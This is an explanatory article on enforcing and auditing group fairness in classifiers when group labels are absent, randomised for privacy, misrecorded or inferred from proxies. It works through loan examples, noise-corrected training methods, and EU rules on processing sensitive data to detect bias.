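# Fair machine learning when the sensitive attribute is private, noisy or inferred

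## Group fairness and the ways a group label can be missing or wrong

Fair machine learning studies whether models treat groups of people differently and how to remove such differences. Most of its methods are for classifiers, models that sort people into categories, such as loan applicants likely to repay and those likely to default. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or sex, is the sensitive attribute, and a person's recorded value for it is their group label. Standard methods assume that the developer has a correct group label for everybody. In practice, many developers have no labels, or have labels that were scrambled for privacy, recorded wrongly or guessed from a surname and an address. How much fairness a developer can still enforce depends largely on where the method uses the labels and what kind of error they contain.

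### Three criteria on one table of loans

A denotes a person's group, Y the outcome label that the classifier is meant to predict (here 1 for repayment), and Ŷ the prediction (1 for approval). Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two alternatives that take the outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), in every group, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0). The disparity is the difference between groups in whichever rate the criterion requires to be equal.

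An invented lender with 200 applicants shows how the three come apart.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 45 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 12 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 57% | 36% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

Equal opportunity holds because the lender approves 75% of repayers in each group (45 of 60 and 30 of 40). Demographic parity fails because the overall approval rates differ by 21 percentage points. Equalised odds also fails, because the lender approves defaulters in group A at three times the rate in group B.

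Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group while choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. This can happen by accident when there is little training data on one group. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, which violates demographic parity by 20 points but satisfies the other two criteria. However, demographic parity needs no outcome labels, which is an advantage in lending because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

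Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not guarantee any of the three criteria because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, data contain "redundant encodings", other features that predict the attribute. Suppose that 90% of group A live in the north of a city and 90% of group B live in the south, and that a lender looks only at addresses, approving 60% of northern applicants and 33% of southern ones. Group A's approval rate is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 33, or about 57%, and group B's is about 36%. This reproduces the disparity in the table, even though the lender never used group membership. If the lender has also deleted the group labels, it cannot detect the disparity.

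### Where a method can intervene

Pre-processing changes the data before training. One such method, reweighing, weights each combination of group and outcome by the share of the data it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Group A's repayers make up 30% of the lender's applicants and would make up 25% if repayment were unrelated to group, so each gets a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. Group B's repayers make up 20% and would also make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 25/20, or 1.25. In the weighted data both groups repay at the same rate, so telling the groups apart helps an ordinary learning algorithm less. A related method, relabelling, instead changes the outcome labels of some training examples. Neither method sets a limit on the resulting model's disparity.

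Constrained training looks for the most accurate classifier among those whose disparity stays within a set bound. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) turns this into a series of ordinary training problems. The algorithm trains a standard classifier, measures the disparity, gives more weight to the mistakes that widen it, and trains again. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from the successive rounds. The constraint compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the bound, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on bias-mitigation methods, points out. For the lender above, the overall approval rate is 46.5% and each group's rate is 10.5 points from it, but the two groups' rates are 21 points apart.

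Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues showed that, for two groups and yes-or-no predictions, a linear programme can find the change that achieves equalised odds with the lowest expected loss. Its four unknowns are the probabilities of approval for each combination of group and original decision. In the loan example, if both kinds of mistake count equally, group A's decisions stay the same. In group B, the lender randomly rejects one in 13 of the applicants it had approved and approves three in 13 of those it had rejected. Group B's true positive rate stays at 75% and its false positive rate rises from 10% to 30%, so both rates match group A's. Group B's accuracy falls from 84% to 72%. Where the model produces a score, the method sets a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation if necessary.

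Adjusting a model's decision thresholds to equalise error rates across groups often fails to help the worst-off group. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) applied equalised-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks built from US census surveys. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both in the whole population and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Tomar explains that all groups must have the same pair of error rates, and these can be no better than what is achievable for the group that is hardest to predict. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, report more favourable results for post-processing. Over thousands of model evaluations on tabular data, they found that post-processing the most accurate available model matched or beat every other method they could test when the methods were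 compared at the same permitted disparity. Tomar's comparison does not hold the permitted disparity equal, so the 13.3-point loss is better read as a result of requiring strict equality than as a defect of post-processing.

The three approaches need group labels at different stages. Pre-processing and constrained training need them for the training data, but the finished classifier can run without them. Post-processing needs a labelled sample to set the rule, and then the label of every applicant when the decision is made. An audit only measures disparity, so it can use a labelled sample that the lender keeps separate from both training and decisions. A bank with labels for 2,000 survey volunteers could therefore audit its model, and perhaps train on the sample, but it could not apply group-specific thresholds to a new customer who declines to state their group.

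### Absent, scrambled, mistaken and guessed labels

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024), in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics*, separate settings where the developer has limited or noisy group labels from those with none. Noisy labels need dividing further because their errors have different sources.

| Situation | What the developer holds | Where errors come from |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No labels, or labels for some people only | People who answer may differ from people who do not |
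| Privatised | Labels that a procedure has randomised on purpose | Chance, at a rate the developer knows |
| Recorded with error | Labels from forms, clerks or old files | Mistakes, at a rate the developer has to estimate |
| Estimated from a proxy | A guess or a probability based on surname, address or another model's output | The features behind the guess |

A wrong group label can do more damage than a missing one. *FairSplit* (2026) presents a training method that uses group labels and tests it on a dataset of celebrity photographs. Without any fairness method, the demographic parity disparity was 52.8 points. The method reduced it to 28.0 when 30% of the labels were removed, but gave no improvement when 30% were flipped at random (53.1). Flipping only 10% of the labels resulted in a disparity of 28.3, about the same as removing 30%. The experiment kept all settings fixed, and a developer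 who knew about the flipped labels might have reduced the disparity somewhat by enforcing fairness more strongly.

That hope depends on the errors being independent of everything else about a person. Suppose a clerk records the wrong group for 20% of the lender's applicants, at random and equally often in both groups. The people on file as group A are then four-fifths group A and one-fifth group B, and their approval rate is 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 36, or 52.8%. The rate for people on file as group B is 40.2%. The apparent disparity is 12.6 points, which is the true 21 multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.2. Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true disparity by dividing by 0.6. A classifier with no disparity on the noisy labels also has none on the true ones. The same principle applies to equal opportunity and equalised odds if the errors are also independent of the outcome, and to error rates that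 differ between groups if both rates are known.

The correction for random errors fails when errors depend on a person's features. In the divided city, a proxy that counts everybody in the north as group A and everybody in the south as group B is right for 90% of people. If its errors were random, the disparity would appear to shrink from about 21 points to 17. Instead it appears to grow to 27 points (60% against 33%), because the address that produces the wrong label also affects the lender's decision. Dividing by 0.8, the correction for random errors, would move the estimate further from the truth, to about 34 points. With the same table of loans, mislabelling 20 people in each group could produce an apparent disparity anywhere between 61 points in favour of group A and 19 points in favour of group B, depending on which 40 people are mislabelled. The error rate alone, even if low, is therefore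 a poor guide to how well a proxy measures disparity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a weak proxy can underestimate or overestimate bias.

Missing labels raise the same question, since people who withhold their group may differ from people who state it. Tomar simulated both possibilities, hiding labels at random in one series and, in another, letting the majority group keep its labels four times as often as everyone else. Across all these settings, hiding labels changed which fairness method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8%, though the repeat also drew different data, so the figures are not strictly comparable. More importantly, Tomar hid labels only from the fairness methods and used the true ones for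 evaluation, which a real auditor with incomplete data could not do.

### Labels randomised for privacy

Privatised labels are the one case in which a developer can be sure that errors are independent of features, because someone designed them that way. The design usually follows differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data change the probability of any output only slightly. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and for any set S of possible outputs,

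Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, which gives more privacy. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about anyone, so it is useless.

In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects the true data and adds randomness to whatever it releases, such as a table of counts or a trained model. The group labels it holds remain correct. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019), for example, adapts the constrained training described above so that the resulting classifier meets the guarantee. The local form has no trusted party, so each person's value is randomised before anyone else receives it, and the inequality has to hold for any two values the person might have had. The developer then works with noisy labels from the start.

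The standard local procedure is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. If the sensitive attribute has k possible values, the procedure reports

- the true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), and
- each of the other values with probability 1 / (e^ε + k − 1).

The first probability is exactly e^ε times the second, the largest ratio the definition permits. With two groups and ε = 1, the procedure reports the true value with probability 2.718/3.718, or about 73% of the time. At ε = 3, this rises to 95%. The probability falls as the number of groups grows, to 40% with five groups at ε = 1.

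For the lender, ε = 1 means that 27% of labels are wrong and that the 21-point disparity appears as 9.7 points. The formula is public, so the developer can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the measured disparity by 0.46. But this also magnifies sampling error, so the developer needs nearly five times as many people to get an estimate as precise as with the true labels.

### Why the labels are missing

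Some organisations never collected group labels, because requesting, checking and protecting them costs money and the labels are of no use for the product. Others asked, but people did not answer. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who hide their sex when applying in a field dominated by the other sex, because they fear discrimination, and report that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Such caution is reasonable, because demographic data has a long history of misuse against vulnerable communities, as Bogen (2024) notes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation.

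The remaining reason is legal, since US credit rules restrict what lenders may ask about race and the European Union restricts sensitive data in general. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless one of ten exceptions applies, according to *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024). The categories cover race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. They do not include age or sex, as *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes, so a European bank faces a much lower barrier when it compares men with women than when it compares ethnic groups.

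Guessing the label does not avoid the prohibition. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that a surname or postcode itself becomes sensitive data once a developer uses it to infer ethnicity, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin and the EU's Court of Justice reads that word broadly. The inferred label is also sensitive, even when it is wrong. Some legal scholars fear that this reading would make nearly all data sensitive. They would count data as sensitive only if someone intends to draw the inference from it, or can do so reliably. The intention test would still cover a developer who sets out to infer ethnicity, but the reliability test might not if the developer argued that its proxy was unreliable.

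*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that EU law had no specific exemption for detecting bias. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, created one in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a from 27 July 2026. The new article extends the exemption to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The lawmakers reasoned that bias also arises in these cases, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a already applies, but the main duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

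The exemption is open to a wide range of organisations but permits only narrow uses. Processing must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, a standard that the final agreement reinstated, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out six conditions. An organisation may use sensitive data only if it cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect them with up-to-date measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and its records must explain why other data would not suffice. The article does not require organisations to look for bias.

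These conditions seem to fit some methods better than others. A developer can train or audit a model with sensitive data and then delete the data. Post-processing with group-specific thresholds uses the label of every new applicant for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. The ban on access by other parties complicates having an outside auditor hold the labels.

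On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for separate amendments to the GDPR. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the amendments would allow sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. KIberblick, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The existing prohibition stands until the two sides agree.

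## Training from group labels with known random error

If a developer knows how often group labels are wrong, and the errors are random, they can train a fair classifier without identifying the wrong labels. The simplest method uses an existing training algorithm and lowers only the tolerance, the largest disparity the developer permits. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) worked out how much lower the tolerance has to be when there are two groups.

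### A tighter tolerance

With two groups, 1 and 0, α is the share of people recorded as group 1 who belong to group 0, and β is the share of people recorded as group 0 who belong to group 1. These shares differ from the error rates, which measure how often the label is wrong among the true members of each group. The difference matters whenever the groups are unequal in size.

Let r₁ and r₀ be the approval rates in the true groups. If the errors are random, the people recorded in the wrong group are a random sample of their true group and have its approval rate. The approval rates in the noisy groups are then mixtures:

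- recorded as group 1: (1 − α) r₁ + α r₀
- recorded as group 0: β r₁ + (1 − β) r₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − α − β)(r₁ − r₀). The noisy disparity is therefore the true disparity multiplied by 1 − α − β, and the true disparity is at most τ exactly when the noisy one is at most τ(1 − α − β). One sentence in the paper puts the factor on the wrong side, but the theorem and its proof agree with the version given here. When α + β = 1, both noisy groups have the same composition, so the labels are useless.

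The developer estimates α and β, multiplies the tolerance by the factor, and then runs any algorithm that accepts a limit on the disparity. The same method works for equal opportunity, except that α and β must be estimated only for people with a positive outcome.

The tightened tolerance applies to the disparity between the two groups, but the reductions algorithm described earlier limits each group's distance from the overall rate. Lamy and colleagues show that the larger of the two groups' distances equals the disparity times the larger group's share of the population. Converting the tolerance therefore depends on the groups' shares, and noise changes the recorded shares. A developer can skip the conversion by halving the tightened tolerance, which is always strict enough.

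### Small groups at ε = 1

With two groups, randomised response at ε = 1 flips 26.9% of the labels. The table shows the effect on 1,000 people, first split into two equal groups and then with a 10% minority.

| | 500 and 500 | 100 and 900 |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded in the smaller (or first) group | 500 | 315 |
| Of these, real members | 366 | 73 |
| α | 27% | 77% |
| β | 27% | 4% |
| 1 − α − β | 0.46 | 0.19 |
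| A true disparity of 0.10 appears as | 0.046 | 0.019 |

The flipping probability is the same in both columns. But 27% of the 900 majority members (243 people) are recorded in the minority, along with only 73% of the 100 minority members (73 people). Most people recorded in the minority therefore belong to the majority, so the approval rate calculated from the noisy minority labels mostly reflects majority applicants.

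A developer who overlooks this and tightens a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.046, the right value for groups of equal size, would allow a true disparity of up to 0.24 against the minority. The right value here, 0.019, is hard to enforce because the noisy disparity has a standard error of about 0.011 with 10,000 applicants and approval rates near 50%, so a classifier could meet the tolerance by chance. Dividing by 0.19 to estimate the true disparity raises the standard error to 0.056, compared with 0.017 for true labels. Matching the precision of true labels would take about 11 times as many people, or nearly five times as many if the groups were equal in size.

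Weaker privacy helps the minority considerably. At ε = 3, the factor is 0.69 for the 10% minority and 0.91 for equal groups.

### Tests of the rescaled tolerance

Lamy and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset from the news organisation ProPublica that is common in fairness research. The task was to predict reoffending for 7,918 people from 10 features, with race as the sensitive attribute. They flipped 15% of the race labels in each group, which corresponds to ε = 1.73, and measured disparity with the true labels. They averaged the results over three random splits of the data and reported them as curves, without exact figures.

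With the rescaled tolerance, the classifier's disparity stayed close to the requested limit, and it made slightly more errors than a classifier trained on true labels. A classifier trained on the noisy labels without correction clearly exceeded the limit. Guessing which labels are wrong and repairing them before training lost much more accuracy. It also works against the purpose of privatised labels, because it tries to infer individuals' groups.

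The methods ranked in the same order on records of 3,738 Black and white law students, where the task was to predict who passes the bar exam. The researchers flipped 20% of the group labels in one group and none in the other, to imitate a group whose members sometimes conceal their membership. In another test, on income data, they raised the flipping rate from 1% to 48%. At the highest rates, even the rescaled method performed far worse than training with true labels, as expected, because a 48% rate with groups of equal size gives a scaling factor of only 0.04.

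Each experiment uses only three splits, so the curves are weak evidence and the proof matters more. The experiments mainly show that ignoring the noise leads to worse outcomes in practice, which is consistent with the *FairSplit* results.

### Fair on noisy groups, fair on true groups

A tolerance of zero needs no rescaling, because zero times any factor is zero. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, extended this observation to any number of groups. They assume that randomised response produced the labels, so the noise is independent of features and outcomes. A predictor that does not use the noisy label then has equal rates across the noisy groups if and only if it has equal rates across the true groups. The result covers demographic parity, equalised odds, equal accuracy, and equal error rates among positive or negative predictions.

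If every true group has the rate c, then so does every noisy group, because each noisy group's rate is a weighted average of the true groups' rates. The converse also holds. With k groups, the k averages give k linear equations in the k unknown true rates. Randomised response gives every noisy group a different mixture of the true groups, so these equations have exactly one solution. If all the averages equal c, that solution is for every true rate to equal c.

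The argument holds only if misrecorded people are treated the same as the rest of their true group. A predictor that uses the noisy label breaks this condition. The lender in the earlier example approves 57% of group A and 36% of group B, but after randomisation at ε = 1 it sees rates of 51% and 42%. If it then approves one in six of the rejected applicants recorded as group B, both recorded groups have an approval rate of 51%. But some of the extra approvals go to members of A recorded as B, while members of B recorded as A get none. The approval rates for the true groups are 59% and 44%, so 15 points of the original 21-point gap remain.

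Mozannar and colleagues constructed a more extreme counterexample, in which the other features reveal each person's true group. When adapted to the 10% minority above, their predictor approves 65% of the majority members recorded as minority, 52% of the majority members recorded correctly, and no minority members. Each recorded group has an approval rate of 50%, so an audit based on the noisy labels would find perfect parity.

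Even for predictors that ignore the label, the equivalence holds only for exact equality in the whole population. On a finite sample some disparity always remains, and it looks smaller when measured with the noisy labels, so a developer still needs the true rates.

### Recovering the true rates

The same linear equations can be solved backwards. In the loan example, the lender approves 12 of group A's 40 defaulters and 6 of group B's 60, so the true false positive rates are 30% and 10%. After randomisation at ε = 1, the expected counts are:

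| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 45.4 | 54.6 |
| Approved | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 13.9% |

To find how many defaulters actually belong to A, the lender computes (0.731 × 45.4 − 0.269 × 54.6) / 0.462, which is 40. The same formula applied to the approved defaulters gives (0.731 × 10.4 − 0.269 × 7.6) / 0.462, or 12. Dividing 12 by 40 gives the true approval rate for defaulters in A, 30%.

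With k groups, the noisy counts equal the true counts multiplied by a k × k matrix. Each diagonal entry is the probability of a true report, and each other entry is the probability of a particular false report. Multiplying the noisy counts by the inverse of this matrix recovers the true counts on average. The inverse has negative entries, so in a small sample the estimated size of a small group can be negative.

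### Training in two stages

Mozannar and colleagues use a two-stage method, with half of the data for each stage. In the first, they train on the noisy labels with a tight tolerance on the fairness constraint. They add a second stage because a flexible model can satisfy the constraint on its training data but violate it on new people, and label noise magnifies the violation.

1. The developer trains a predictor with the reductions algorithm, treating the noisy labels as if they were true. The predictor uses only the other features.
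2. On the second half, the developer recovers this predictor's true error rates by matrix inversion. It then chooses a probability of approval for each combination of first-stage decision and noisy label. A linear programme finds the probabilities with the lowest error among those that equalise the true rates.

The second stage resembles the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues, except that the constraint applies to the recovered rates. It can safely use the noisy label because the first-stage predictor ignores that label, so its true rates can be recovered. The known randomisation then determines how any rule based on the noisy label affects each true group.

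To reach true demographic parity by approving more people recorded as group B, the lender has to approve 60% of those it had rejected, whereas the naive correction approved one in six. Both true groups then have an approval rate of 64%. With true labels, the lender would have needed to approve only 33% of group B's rejected applicants, and both groups would have had an approval rate of 57%. The corrected decisions also look unfair when judged by recorded group, since 76% of applicants recorded as B get a loan, compared with 51% of those recorded as A. Two applicants with identical features can receive different decisions because of a random draw, and every new applicant has to supply a randomised label.

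Privacy enters the theoretical guarantee through a penalty C = (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1), which is the diagonal entry of the inverted matrix. For two groups it is 1.05 at ε = 3, 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. For five groups at ε = 1 it is 3.3. With n people in the data, the final predictor's disparity is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(8kC² / m²) × √(ln(64/δ) / 2n),

where m is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. The required sample therefore grows with the fourth power of C. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 with two groups multiplies it by about 2,000. Halving m multiplies it by 16, which is the small-group problem again.

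The formula is more useful for these proportions than for its absolute values. For the lender at ε = 1, it would require about 360 million applicants to guarantee a disparity below 10 points with 95% probability, although far fewer would be enough in practice. The second stage removes the complexity of the model from the formula, but it adds C to the bound on the predictor's error. That bound did not depend on privacy after the first stage, whereas now stronger privacy reduces accuracy as well.

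An experiment by Mozannar and colleagues fits this account. They used the Adult dataset, 48,842 people from US census records, to predict incomes above $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained logistic regression models on 10 random splits, each with three-quarters of the data for training. At every privacy level they plotted, the two-stage predictor had a lower disparity than a first-stage predictor trained on all the training data. It was also less accurate, though its accuracy improved as ε rose. At small ε, the first-stage constraint had no effect because the noisy disparity was already within the tolerance.

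If people withhold their group at random, accuracy still benefits from the whole dataset, but the fairness guarantee depends on the number of people who disclose it. Randomising the labels has a similar effect to having fewer of them. For equalised odds, the people who disclose their group give a valid estimate even if willingness to disclose depends on group and outcome, provided that it does not depend on anything else that influences the prediction.

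### Several groups with unequal error rates

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, moved the inversion into training. The resulting classifier does not need anyone's group label to make a decision. Because error rates may differ between groups, a matrix H gives the probability that a member of each true group has each label.

During training, the algorithm computes a corrected rate for every group. For demographic parity, it applies the inverse of H separately to the counts of approved people and the counts of all people, then divides the first result by the second for each group. Because it corrects the two counts separately, the method also works for measures that a rescaled tolerance can't handle, such as the false discovery rate, which is the share of approved applicants who default. The denominator of that rate changes whenever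 the classifier changes, so α and β change too, and no single rescaling factor can be fixed before training.

The constraint requires the lowest group's corrected rate to be at least τ times the highest group's. A τ of 0.8 corresponds to the 80% rule for disparate impact. Celis and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the classifier has a training loss no higher than the best fair classifier's and a true ratio only slightly below τ. The proof assumes that every label is right more than half the time. Randomised response with five groups at ε = 1 fails this condition because it reports the true group only 40% of the time, although its matrix is still invertible. The guarantee also weakens when a group's approved members make up a tiny share of the data.

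They compared the method with a rescaled tolerance on Adult and on a version of COMPAS with 6,172 people. In the two-group tests, 30% of group labels were wrong in one group and 10% in the other. With three racial groups, 30% were wrong for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. Each cell shows accuracy, then the lowest group rate of positive predictions divided by the highest, averaged over 50 runs.

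| Method | Adult, sex | COMPAS, sex | COMPAS, three races |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80%, 0.31 | 67%, 0.78 | 67%, 0.66 |
| Noisy labels, uncorrected, τ = 0.9 | 76%, 0.68 | 67%, 0.79 | 58%, 0.86 |
| Rescaled tolerance, 0.10 | 78%, 0.69 | 64%, 0.85 | – |
| Rescaled tolerance, 0.04 | 67%, 0.85 | 58%, 0.94 | – |
| Corrected constraints, τ = 0.7 | 77%, 0.74 | 67%, 0.79 | 66%, 0.73 |
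| Corrected constraints, τ = 0.9 | 76%, 0.85 | 63%, 0.86 | 55%, 0.91 |

On Adult, the corrected constraints reached a ratio of 0.85 with accuracy nine percentage points higher than the rescaled tolerance. However, 24% of people in that dataset have high incomes, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone would also be right 76% of the time. On COMPAS with two groups, the methods perform about equally well. With three groups, where the rescaled tolerance does not apply, the stricter setting lowers accuracy to 55%, compared with about 53% for predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

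The comparison favours the corrected constraints because its score is a ratio, which they control directly, whereas the rescaled tolerance controls a difference. It also makes all the methods look fairer than they were, because Celis and colleagues used noisy group labels in the test data too. In equal groups with these error rates, a true ratio of 0.50 would appear as 0.64. The table therefore does not show how fair any of the classifiers were to the true groups.

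### When nobody knows the error rates

All three methods assume that the error rates are known, which is realistic when the developer does the randomising. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at LinkedIn, which applies randomised response to self-reported race in six categories before measuring the fairness of its ranking systems. However, only about 6% of US members have reported their race, and knowing the error rate does not correct for any bias from who chose to answer. LinkedIn also combines these reports with estimates based on surname and location, whose error rates it did not set.

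When labels come from forms or old files, the developer has to estimate their error rates, and a wrong estimate affects the result. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the developer assumes that 15% of labels are wrong when 25% are. The developer then multiplies the disparity limit by 0.70 instead of 0.50, so an intended limit of 0.10 permits a true disparity of 0.14. Lamy and colleagues varied the assumed rate in their law school experiment, where the true rate was 20%. The rescaled method gave results close to those with true labels as long as the estimate was reasonably accurate, but the label-repairing method's results changed greatly with small changes in the assumed rate.

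Error rates can be estimated without true labels by finding people whose group is certain. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) applies this idea to insurance. Its method predicts each customer's expected claims once for every group and averages the predictions with fixed weights, so the price does not depend on the customer's own group. When the labels are noisy, it corrects the training with the same kind of matrix inversion. If the error rate is unknown, it estimates the rate from an "anchor point", a set of features that occurs in only one group. For example, nearly all customers with a childbirth claim are women, so if 73% of them are recorded as women, labels are right about 73% of the time. In practice, the method trains a model to predict the noisy label and uses its highest predicted probability as the estimate of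 how often labels are right.

The estimate of π, the probability of a true report, is too low if no true anchor exists. For example, if the most telling features identify women with only 90% certainty and labels are right 73% of the time, the highest probability of being labelled a woman would be about 68%. Zhang and colleagues show that underestimates do more harm than overestimates when the labels are very noisy, because with two groups the correction divides by 2π − 1. If π is 0.60, the correct multiplier is 5, but an estimate of 0.65 gives 3.3 and an estimate of 0.55 gives 10.

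A small sample with true labels is a more direct remedy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) tests whether features act as proxies for a group. It uses such a sample to measure the average estimated label among true members and among non-members, and these two averages are enough to correct the test. In its example, 95% of a set of people belong to the group but only 86% appear to, so an uncorrected test would miss the proxy.

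### When errors depend on features

Measuring the error rates does not help if errors are related to the decision. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* still assumes that, within each true group, the average error is the same whatever a person's features. This assumption fails in the divided city from the previous section, where the lender records everyone in the north as A and everyone in the south as B, so errors depend on where a person lives.

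Suppose the lender approves 60 of the 90 A members in the north and none of the 10 B members there. In the south it approves all 10 A members and 50 of the 90 B members. Both recorded groups have an approval rate of 60%, but the true rates are 70% for A and 50% for B. The lender can do this without the recorded label, using only the address and some other feature that separates the groups within each district. The equivalence fails because A members in the south, whose labels are wrong, are approved more often than A members in the north.

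*ℓBISG* (2026) studies race labels predicted from surname and place of residence, so the errors depend on both. If surname does not help to explain the outcome among people of the same race and place, the measured disparity within each place still shrinks towards zero in proportion to the total misclassification rate. The errors can therefore depend on a feature without harm if the feature meets this condition.

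Real proxies often fail to meet even this weaker condition. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites evidence that Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard method for estimating race from surname and address, makes errors that are correlated with outcomes. The factor 1 − α − β is therefore unreliable for such labels.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, drop the assumption about where errors come from. They need only a limit on how far each noisy group's data can differ from the true group's. They estimate this limit with a pretrained model, then train for the worst case within it. Their fairness measure compares how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones in different groups. In a preliminary experiment, they flipped up to half of the training labels in income and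 deepfake-detection data, and the unfairness of existing methods rose with the share flipped. The flips were random, so the experiment does not test the harder case of non-random errors, which the theory also covers. The theory is weakest for small groups. Without the worst-case training, it allows a true fairness violation as large as the difference between the noisy and true groups. That difference can be 0.77 or more when 77% of a recorded minority belongs to the majority, so the theory then rules out very little.

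## How local noise, private training and encryption affect fairness

An organisation can protect group labels with local noise, with central differential privacy (where a trusted holder keeps the true labels) or with encryption, which lets a company and a regulator compute with labels that neither can read. Studies of local noise mostly report that it makes classifiers fairer, while studies of private training often report that it harms small groups. Much of this contrast arises because the studies randomise different things and measure different disparities.

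### Local noise as a fairness method

Randomising the group labels in the training data changes a classifier only if training uses them. If a lender's model takes the group label as an input and group A repays more often, the model learns to favour people labelled A. Noise weakens the association between label and repayment, so the model relies less on the label. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) cites experiments by Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi in which noisy labels reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy. In later experiments, Makhlouf and colleagues found that disparity fell more when privacy was stronger and when they randomised several attributes instead of one.

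Noise can also make a classifier less fair. Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues formally analysed randomised response and identified when it increases or reduces fairness, which depends on the privacy level and the data. For example, a credit score might understate how often members of group B repay. A model that knows each applicant's group can correct for this, but noise in the group labels removes part of the correction.

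Randomised response gives both groups the same error rate, although local differential privacy does not require this. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh looked for the local mechanism that makes the training data as fair as possible at a given ε. They measure unfairness in the data as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive outcomes. For the lender with 200 applicants, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so the data gap is 20 percentage points.

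For two groups, the optimal mechanism depends only on ε and on which group is smaller:

- members of the larger group report their true group with probability 1/2;
- members of the smaller group report theirs with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at ε = 1.

A member of the larger group then reports belonging to it 50% of the time, and a member of the smaller group reports belonging to the larger group 18% of the time. The first probability is e times the second, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. The table compares the mechanism with randomised response at ε = 1.

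| | Randomised response | Optimal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, equal groups | 73% | 66% |
| Correct labels, 10% minority | 73% | 53% |
| A 20-point data gap appears as, equal groups | 9.2 points | 7.0 points |
| A 20-point data gap appears as, 10% minority | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |
| People needed to match an audit of 1,000 true labels, equal groups | 4,700 | 9,000 |
| People needed to match an audit of 1,000 true labels, 10% minority | 11,200 | 27,700 |

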